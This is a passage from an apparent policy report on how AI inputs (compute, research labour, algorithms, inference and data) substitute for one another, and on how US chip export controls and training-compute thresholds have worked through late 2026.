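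Even a reliable estimate of *σ* would not be enough to show whether the inputs are substitutes in the sense used so far. When a lab loses compute, each researcher gets less done, which lowers the value of labour, but research also becomes scarcer, which raises labour's value. With constant returns to scale, the second effect is larger only if *σ* exceeds the elasticity of demand for research, the percentage by which a lab expands its research when the cost of research falls by 1%. With an estimate of 2.58, the two inputs are substitutes if that elasticity is 2 and complements if it is 3. With an estimate near zero, they are complements in almost any case.

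Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the findings on compute and labour inconclusive. They ask whether AI systems that help with AI research could keep accelerating it without any growth in other inputs. Experimental compute is one of several bottlenecks that might stop them, along with human labour, inference compute, training compute and data. Some theorists assume that research tasks are hard to substitute for one another. For instance, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets the elasticity between tasks below 1 by assumption, so it adds no evidence on the question.

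One experiment on AI labour suggests a bottleneck. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, and newer agents may get further.

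A cleaner estimate would require labs to give their teams random amounts of staff and compute, which would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If either alone would help little but both together would help a lot, the inputs are hard to substitute for each other.

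### How much compute a discovery takes

Barnett's catalogue of 36 algorithmic improvements, all used in the openly released models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, allows a more direct test of a cap. Barnett estimated the compute used for the experiments in each improvement's original paper and checked whether it would have fitted under various limits. A cap on total operations equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have allowed about half of the improvements, the same share as the cap of eight H100s mentioned earlier. Nine of the 36 took almost no operations.

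The number of operations used to develop an algorithmic improvement rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year, among improvements for which it could be measured. The capacity of the hardware used rose by a factor of about 2.1 a year, while performance per dollar rose by a factor of only 1.3. If these trends continue to 2028, the median discovery will use about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow algorithmic progress, although it would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

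The count could be too high or too low. It omits failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the discoveries used more compute than it shows. But researchers under a cap would economise by running smaller experiments, dropping weak ideas sooner or keeping their chips busy for longer. The catalogue also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out whatever the leading companies have kept secret.

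The count also gives every discovery the same weight. The Transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models, is one of the 36. Its inventors used a single machine with about a hundredth of the capacity of eight H100s, so neither cap would have stopped them.

### Gains that grow with scale

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain that estimate. They trained small models with and without the main improvements of those years, and added published estimates for improvements they could not test. Together, these could account for a factor of less than 100. The Transformer mattered far more than most of the other improvements.

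The gap shrinks if gains depend on scale. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extending the curves for the two designs gives a gain of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and 352 times at 2023 levels.

Developers also learned to divide their compute more evenly between larger models and more data. The benefit of this second improvement also grows with scale, and it had reached a factor of 3.7 by 2023. Everything else in the reconstruction contributes a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, with the first improvement included, these factors come to about 3,360. The two improvements that depend on scale account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

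Most of this is extrapolated from small experiments. The largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), while the 2023 figures are for training runs of about 10²² operations. Few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that someone might find better settings for them, which would narrow the gap between the two designs.

If the result is roughly right, training compute and algorithms have been complements. A tighter cap on training compute makes a Transformer less valuable because its owner can no longer use it at the scale where it does best. Algorithmic progress, as researchers usually measure it, would then slow under a cap even if new ideas kept arriving at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and algorithm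 quality. With 10 units of compute, raising quality from 4 to 10 raises capability from 40 to 100, and raising it further to 20 adds nothing. With 5 units, capability cannot exceed 25.

They also raise the best objection to applying this to a long-lasting cap. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because growing compute made those the ones worth finding. If compute stayed scarce for years, researchers would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some academic labs already do, and compute and algorithms might then behave like substitutes. The closest real-world test of this is the work of Chinese developers under chip limits.

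### Why estimates of yearly progress differ

The estimates of algorithmic progress cited so far range from a factor of 3 to 60 a year, partly because they count different things. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3.5 a year. It measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, so its estimate includes gains from post-training, the further training that follows pretraining.

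Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score. They then looked at families of models whose developer had trained them in the same way with different amounts of compute. On average, multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.7) raised the score by 0.168. At a fixed amount of compute, the score of the best models rose by 0.297 a year, which they attribute to algorithms. The compute needed for a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of

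e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The denominator is the weak point because it is estimated from only three model families, with four models in each. The Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4 a year and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. They differ because extra compute seems to have improved Llama 3.1 less, and the method attributes any improvement not explained by compute to algorithms. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues trust Llama 3.1 least but found no strong reason to exclude it.

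The last column of the table shows how long each rate of progress would take to cancel a halving of the cap on training compute.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Months to offset a halved cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, small scale | 1.5 times | 21 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, growing scale | 2.1 times | 11 |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pretraining | 2.8 times | 8 |
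| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Includes post-training | 3.5 times | 7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Includes post-training | 6 times | 5 |

All these estimates cover periods when compute was growing. The top row comes closest to conditions under a cap because it holds scale fixed, but it leaves out post-training. The rate also depends on the baseline architecture. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger Transformers of a newer kind, which use only part of the model for each piece of text, improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers. A regulator deciding how quickly to lower a compute threshold needs a comparison like the one with ordinary Transformers, but most published rates are closer to the one with LSTMs.

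### Trading training for inference

Chess and Go programs showed early on that search during play and training beforehand can partly substitute for each other. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* contrasts IBM's Deep Blue, which examined more than 100 million chess positions a second, with DeepMind's AlphaGo. AlphaGo had learned which moves were promising, so it reached superhuman play in a more complex game while examining far fewer positions. Language models can do the reverse, using long reasoning or repeated attempts to compensate for less training. Repeated attempts help most when a program can check whether an answer is correct.

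Two numbers that Cunningham and colleagues report give a rough estimate of how much extra inference compute makes up for less training compute. They describe the work that AI systems can do as inference compute multiplied by capability to the power *γ*. Experiments that Villalobos and Atkinson reviewed in 2023 imply a *γ* between 0.15 and 0.3. On the same capability scale, 1% more training compute raises capability by about 6.5%, and so raises the work done by between 1% and 2%. A developer with a tenth of the training compute would therefore need between 9 and 90 times as much inference compute to do the same work. The formula with equal weights in the first section implied ten times, which is near the low end of that range.

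The range is only as reliable as *γ*, which Cunningham and colleagues calculated by dividing one study's result by another's, although the two studies used different tasks and different generations of models. Their estimate also predates current reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length effectively. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues, the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though each answer cost much more.

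Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much the developer will use the model. Suppose a developer would normally use 100 units of compute on training and 100 on inference. With a tenth of the training, it would save 90 units but need 800 to 8,800 more for inference to serve the same customers. If it wanted the model only for a few hard problems that normally took 1 unit of inference in total, the extra inference would be 8 to 88 units, less than the saving. A training cap is therefore easier to evade for somebody who wants a few very valuable results, such as the design of a weapon, than for a business with millions of users or a fraudster who needs a model to write millions of messages.

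Even without a cap, developers have already shifted away from larger training runs. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4.5. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. Better algorithms and longer reasoning both contributed to that gain, but the comparison can't separate their effects. A limit on training compute set slightly below GPT-4.5's level would probably not have blocked GPT-5, a considerably more capable model.

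This does not make training and inference substitutes in the economic sense. After a tenfold cut in training compute, an hour of inference does between a ninth and a ninetieth of the work it did before. A customer who needs one particular answer may buy many more hours, but a customer who pays for the amount of work done gets less for the price of each hour and may buy fewer. For a formula of this form, training and inference are complements if the elasticity of demand for AI work is above 1, meaning that customers spend more in total when the work becomes cheaper, and substitutes if it is below 1.

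The evidence suggests that customers spend more on inference in total when each unit becomes cheaper. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites an estimate that the cost of a unit of inference fell by 90% in 18 months, and predicts that the total cost of inference will keep rising anyway. Models also improved over that period, which would have attracted customers even without a price cut, so this is weak evidence about how customers respond to price alone.

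Training and inference compute may therefore shift from substitutes to complements over time. While a developer still has idle chips to move to inference, the two look like strong substitutes. Over several years, weaker models would attract fewer customers, so the developer would buy fewer chips for inference as well. In the simple two-input model, the case for a tax was weakest when the inputs were complements and their shocks were positively correlated.

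### Data and compute

Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, describe how data and compute combine. A common one gives a model's error in predicting text as

E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and *E* is the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results. Training compute is roughly 6 times *N* times *D*, so a cap on compute limits the product of model size and data and lets the developer choose the mix.

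A limit on data works differently, because more compute can make up for lost data only up to a point. As an invented example, suppose *A* and *B* are both 1, both exponents are one half, and *E* is small enough to ignore. With 100 units each of parameters and data, the error is 0.2. If a rule halves the data, the developer can get back to 0.2 with a larger model and 46% more compute. Halving the data also reduces the benefit of another unit of compute by 29%, so data and compute are complements. If the rule leaves only a quarter of the data, the data term alone is 0.2, and no amount of compute can bring the error back down to 0.2. The exact point depends on the numbers, but any formula of this shape has one.

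Better data can replace some compute. Gundlach and colleagues discuss a large comparison of training datasets. The newest dataset reached the same performance with a tenth of the compute, according to its creators, while most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, some of the progress credited to algorithms in the table of yearly rates comes from better filtering and from material that developers commission for post-training. A cap on compute would not restrict either.

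Developers can also turn compute into data. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself, so its supply of training data depended only on how long DeepMind ran it. The method worked because the rules of Go determine who has won. Synthetic data for language models also works best when there is a reliable way to check results. A model attempts many mathematical or programming problems, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the rest become training data. If the model solves one problem in ten, each useful example takes about ten attempts, so harder material requires more compute. When answers are hard to check, as with a laboratory procedure that somebody would have to carry out, the generated data mostly repeats what the model has already learned.

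A limit on data can therefore be most effective in fields where checking is hard, such as biology. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats from the training data of several models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

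That last result is a form of leakage, from training data to information supplied during inference. Filtering suits a regulator worried about one specific kind of knowledge, because it leaves the rest of the model intact and costs developers little. It would do much less about dangers that come from general abilities such as programming, because the data behind those abilities also makes the model useful. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology left in its training data, and experiments on small models can't rule this out.

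### Whether demand for the inputs moves together

All the main inputs have been growing fast. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues show the training compute of notable models growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and the staff of frontier labs by a factor of 2 to 3 a year between 2023 and 2025. Because the inputs have grown together, it is hard to separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms. But the correlation that matters for the theory is between unexpected changes in the inputs, since a regulator can foresee a steady trend and set the cap or tax accordingly.

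There are good reasons to expect many of these inputs to rise and fall together. One is the earlier example of a rush of customers. Another is that frontier developers depend on outside investors for most of their spending, so a change in investors' confidence affects the budgets for chips, staff and data at the same time. Nobody seems to have estimated how strong these correlations are.

Some of the biggest surprises have favoured one input over the others. Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, raised the value of inference most. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share left for other uses must have fallen. Such shocks lower the correlation between inference and other inputs.

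Unexpected progress in algorithms is also hard to detect. Ho and colleagues used artificial data to test how soon they could detect a doubling in the pace of progress from their capability score. It usually took two to three months, but the method also raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases where the pace had not changed. In the real data, they found that frontier progress became 1.95 times as fast from April 2024. A regulator who wanted to tighten a compute cap whenever algorithms improved unexpectedly would have to accept frequent false alarms or wait longer for better evidence.

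The table gives the most likely signs on this evidence. The short run is the period before developers can buy chips, hire staff or redirect their research.

| Pair of inputs | Substitution in the short run | Substitution in the long run | Correlation of shocks | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute and research labour | Probably complements | Unclear, since the two estimates conflict | Probably positive, through shared budgets | Weak |
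| Training compute and algorithms | Complements | Perhaps substitutes, if researchers turn to methods that suit small runs | Unclear, since only trends are known | Moderate for past gains, very weak for behaviour under a cap |
| Training compute and inference compute | Substitutes, because chips can change use | Probably complements | Probably positive, but lower when new methods favour inference | Moderate for the exchange rate, weak for developers' responses |
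| Compute and data | Complements | Substitutes where a program can check synthetic data, otherwise complements | Probably positive, through shared budgets | Moderate for the scaling formula, weak for developers' responses |

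## Chip export controls and training-compute thresholds in practice

Two kinds of policy already act on a single AI input. The United States restricts the chips companies may sell to China, and the European Union and some American states place duties on developers whose training runs exceed a fixed number of operations. Neither is strictly a cap, because the export controls have for most of their history limited the speed of each chip rather than the number of chips, and the thresholds let developers train models of any size.

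### Chip controls from 2022 to late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. It tightened them a year later with rules including its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). In December 2024, it added some types of high-bandwidth memory (Holland & Knight, 2024), which AI chips need to move data quickly.

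Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains that the controls cover any chip with a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and some slower chips too. TPP is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and an H100 has about 16,000. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for China, such as the H20. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for those too, and RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) reports that Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result.

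A limit on the speed of each chip works more like a tax than a cap, because it raises the cost of compute without limiting how much a developer can buy. A developer who cannot buy one fast chip can buy several slow ones, but pays more for electricity, space and networking.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much faster chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, and the chips had to pass through the United States, where they incurred a 25% tariff. According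 to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026), the US government approved ten buyers and let each buy up to 75,000 chips.

For the first time, the United States had put both a cap and a tax on the same input. But the cap moved with American demand, much like the carbon caps indexed to GDP that Newell and Pizer studied. If American customers bought 2 million chips, China could buy up to 1 million, and a boom that raised American purchases to 3 million would raise China's limit to 1.5 million. Chinese demand would probably rise in the same boom, so the cap would loosen when a fixed cap would have held use down.

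The American cap had little effect in practice because the Chinese government restricted H200 imports to encourage companies to use domestic chips. Financial Express reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, far below the cap of 75,000, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without explaining why. The tariff had by then applied for less than a year, too short a time to learn how Chinese buyers respond to a price.

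### Rented, domestic and smuggled chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier advice that export rules did not cover computing services, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The rules therefore left a close substitute for buying chips unrestricted, since a rented H100 does the same calculations as an owned one.

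The Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That is about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The limit applies to linked sites taken together, and the rule also covers a customer who trains models on behalf of a restricted company (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

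The new limit is on hardware capacity, so a developer willing to wait can still perform many operations. At 40% of their rated speed, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They could complete a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about four months and perform 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, just short of the European threshold. The limit would be a much greater obstacle to a developer who wanted to run many experiments at once or serve millions of customers.

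One forecast indicates roughly how much compute Chinese companies had been renting. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies expected the new rules to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in its last reported quarter, or $9.6 billion at an annual rate. If the forecast is roughly right, leakage into rented compute was several times larger than the direct trade that the controls allowed, although the forecast also includes the effect of new licence requirements for five countries.

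Colette Kress of Nvidia said the export controls would not affect total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. While chips are scarce, a control on one group of buyers mostly moves compute to another group. That may serve the controls' purpose of keeping an American lead. It would be much less useful to a regulator who wanted to lower the total risk from AI, unless the new owners used the chips more safely.

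Chinese chips are a slower substitute for Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese firms intensified work on their own chips after the 2022 controls, and that Huawei's Ascend 910C has made significant progress but is still slower than Nvidia's best. Some American officials concluded that selling the H200 would slow this effort. If they are right, a tight limit can reduce a rival's compute in the short run but increase it later, by creating a supply that the regulator cannot control. The Chinese government seems to have accepted the same reasoning, since it held back imports even though, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, Chinese companies faced growing demand for compute.

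Smuggling is the hardest response to measure. The November 2026 rule requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the controls themselves give officials no way to check who uses a chip after its sale. Smuggled chips therefore add an unknown amount to Chinese compute, and that amount probably rises with demand.

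### Efficiency and learning from stronger models

Developers can also respond to a chip shortage by using chips more efficiently. The table gives Epoch AI's (2026) estimates of training compute and each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private.

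| Model | Developer's country | Released | Weights | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | Open | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
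| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

DeepSeek used only 27% more compute to train V3.2 than it had used for V3 a year earlier, but V3.2 scored 13 points higher. For comparison, Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 at 8 points. Part of V3.2's gain came from reasoning at length before answering.

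The main evidence that scarcity caused this efficiency is how DeepSeek trained V3. It used H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China with slower links between chips, and its engineers rewrote low-level software to work around those links. They would have had less reason to do so with better hardware. But developers with plenty of chips also became more efficient. OpenAI, which faced no export controls, trained gpt-oss-120b with about as much compute as the Chinese models. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, which gives developers a reason to build them even when chips are plentiful.

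There is also good evidence that compute continued to limit Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips, not money, was the company's main problem. The flat trend in DeepSeek's training compute fits that account, as does the amount Chinese companies appear to have spent renting chips abroad.

The two claims contradict each other only if efficiency gains made up for all the compute that developers lost. A shortage can make efficiency research more valuable and still leave a developer behind where it would have been. That would be partial leakage, which would fit the earlier suggestion that a lasting shortage turns compute and algorithms into substitutes. However, one company's engineering is weak evidence for that suggestion.

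If the export controls led Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently, developers elsewhere could benefit too, because DeepSeek published its methods. A technique that halves the compute needed for a given result is useful even to a company with ten times as many chips. A cap on some developers can therefore make uncapped developers more capable, both by prompting techniques they can adopt and by leaving more chips for them to buy.

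Developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models this way. The stronger model's owner supplies the compute for both its training and its answers, so export controls on the developer's access to chips don't limit either.

A rough calculation shows how much these other inputs might matter. Kimi K2.5 scored within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about one-eleventh of the training compute. At the yearly rates of 3.5 and 6 in the previous section, ordinary algorithmic progress over that period would explain a factor of only 1.8 to 2.3. The remaining factor of 5 or 6 could come from distillation, unusually good engineering, tuning to public benchmarks, or an error in the GPT-5 compute estimate, which Epoch AI labels speculative, and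 the data aren't enough to distinguish among these explanations.

### The gap between open-weight and closed models

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so people often take the gap between open and closed models as a sign of whether the controls work. Epoch AI found that open models trailed the leading model by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. When it required the open model to score strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

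In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measured the gap in hacking ability between leading open-weight models and closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026) used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The institute gives more weight to the short tasks because it had fewer networks to test on.

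Epoch AI found that the gap in general capability had grown slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025, while the institute found that the gap in hacking had shrunk, from between six and ten months during most of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. These differences are small enough that the choice of tests and models could explain them.

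Some measurement problems make the gap between open and closed models look too small. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks may understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which developers cannot practise on. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

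Even a perfect measurement of the gap between open and closed models would not isolate the effect of the controls, since some open models, such as gpt-oss-120b, are American. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. But American companies also have more money, so Chinese developers might have trailed by several months even with free access to chips. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), a summary of Stanford's AI Index, puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion.

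Distillation makes the gap even harder to interpret. If followers learn from the leader's outputs, they will tend to trail by roughly the time it takes to collect those outputs and train on them. Tighter chip limits might then barely change the gap, even if they greatly reduced what followers could do on their own. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the controls failed.

None of these measurements is a causal estimate. That would require a comparison group of developers who resembled the Chinese ones but kept their access to chips. Simply comparing the years before and after October 2022 would not work, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later and changed AI investment everywhere. A researcher might do better by comparing Chinese companies that had stockpiled chips before the April 2025 licence requirement with those that had not. But companies do not publish the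 size of their stockpiles, and those with large ones probably differed in other ways.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, unless the developer can show otherwise. Developers of models that count as systemic risks must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

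President Biden's 2023 executive order also used a threshold of 10²⁶, but only to require reports to the government. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The compute threshold thus depended on the type of data. This suits a risk that is the product of compute and data, since a modest amount of compute may be enough to make a model dangerous if the data is hazardous. Sastry and colleagues list such narrow models among the main gaps in compute governance.

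Because the lower threshold applied only to models trained "mainly" on biological data, a developer might easily have avoided it by adding other text. For example, a developer that spent 10²⁴ operations on data that was 60% biological could have added other text until the biological share fell to half. This would have raised its compute by only 20% but, if "mainly" meant more than half, moved it from the lower threshold to the higher one. A limit on the amount of biological data would have been harder to avoid this way. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so nobody learned whether developers would have tried this.

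Legal duties that begin at a threshold impose a fixed cost for crossing it, so they resemble neither a cap nor a tax. Suppose a developer would use 10 units of compute without the rule, the threshold is 8, and the value of another unit falls by 1 with each unit used. Going from 8 to 10 is then worth 2 to the developer, so it still uses 10 units if the duties cost 1 but stops at 8 if they cost 3.

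A rule that imposes duties above a compute threshold can make a developer's compute use more variable. Suppose the duties cost 3, the threshold is 8 units, and the developer would otherwise use 10 units in a normal year and 12 in a boom. In a normal year it stops at 8, because the extra 2 units are worth less than the duties cost. In a boom, going from 8 to 12 is worth 8, so it crosses the threshold and uses all 12. If the two kinds of year are equally common, average use falls from 11 to 10, but the standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2. A much larger developer, which would use 20 or 24 units, does not change its use.

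Costly duties triggered by a training-compute threshold would mostly affect developers just above it, and have little effect on the compute used by the frontier developers they are meant for. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects compliance to cost only a small fraction of development costs. If so, even developers near the threshold would hardly change their plans, and any reduction in risk would have to come from the duties themselves rather than from reduced compute. Belfield also considers a stricter version that requires approval before a large training run. This would work like a cap whenever the regulator refused.

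### What training thresholds miss

The models in the earlier table show how poorly training compute now tracks capability. GPT-4, from 2023, is above the European threshold, while Kimi K2.5 is below it despite scoring 22 points higher. Grok 4 is above the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws, while GPT-5 has a higher score but is below the threshold. The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but the GPT-5 estimate would have to be a third too low to change the result.

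Much of the mismatch comes from inputs that the thresholds do not count, including the compute that customers use to run a finished model. In the UK institute's simulated attack, how many steps a model completed depended on how much text it could process, up to 100 million tokens per run. At advertised prices, a run of that length cost about $85 with two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro completed fewer steps, but $85 would cover 71 runs.

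Fine-tuning is another gap in compute thresholds. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5, that would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Removing the safety training from an open-weight model usually takes far less compute, and the UK institute notes that it is often easy.

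Ansari adds that regulators rely on developers to report their own compute. No authority in the EU, the United States or Britain can independently check the figures or find training runs that a developer has split up or not disclosed.

Defenders of the thresholds accept that compute is a crude measure. Belfield argues that regulators use it because they often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release, when somebody may already have misused or stolen the model. Developers know before training starts roughly how much compute they will use. A threshold also spares small developers the paperwork, which would burden them most. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defends compute and cost thresholds as part of a broader case for rules that help governments gather evidence about risks.

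This defence works best where a regulator has another way to reach models that the threshold misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. California has no equivalent power, so its threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the only filter.

### Raising, lowering and staying below the threshold

Regulators have changed how they count compute more than they have changed the thresholds themselves. California's law counts later fine-tuning along with the original training run, and the Commission's guidelines include compute used to generate synthetic training data. California also reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. The Commission can change the European threshold, but Ansari notes that the Act contains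 no formula for doing so.

People disagree even about whether thresholds should rise or fall. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶, which only Grok 4 exceeds among the models in the table. Belfield wants thresholds to rise over time so that they cover only a few frontier systems. Barnett's argument at the start of the report implies that they should fall, since better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a dangerous model. The threshold should follow the frontier upwards if the main worry is that the newest models will have unknown abilities, but it should fall as algorithms improve if the worry is a specific ability, such as helping to make a weapon.

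A developer might also deliberately keep a model's training compute just below a threshold. Economists detect similar behaviour in tax data by looking for "bunching", an unusually large number of people reporting incomes just under the point where a higher rate begins. Open-weight developers have a particular reason to stay under 10²⁵ FLOP, because the EU exempts them from some paperwork unless their model counts as a systemic risk.

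Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for eight leading open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026 cluster between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about half the European threshold. A developer avoiding the duties could have used much more compute without crossing the threshold. A shortage of chips and a preference for models that are cheap to run explain the cluster at least as well as deliberate avoidance does. But the estimates are too rough to rule out avoidance, and Epoch AI has no compute figures for most of the newest closed models.

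### The variability of risk under these policies

To measure how much risk varies under the export controls, a researcher would need to observe Chinese compute through several booms and slumps while the rules stayed the same. But the US government has changed the rules almost every year. Total Chinese compute also includes smuggled and rented chips that nobody counts, and these probably respond most to demand.

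The changing gap between American and Chinese models is not a reliable measure of the effect of chip export controls. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months. That range partly reflects release dates, because the gap grows each day until Chinese developers release a better model, then shrinks suddenly.

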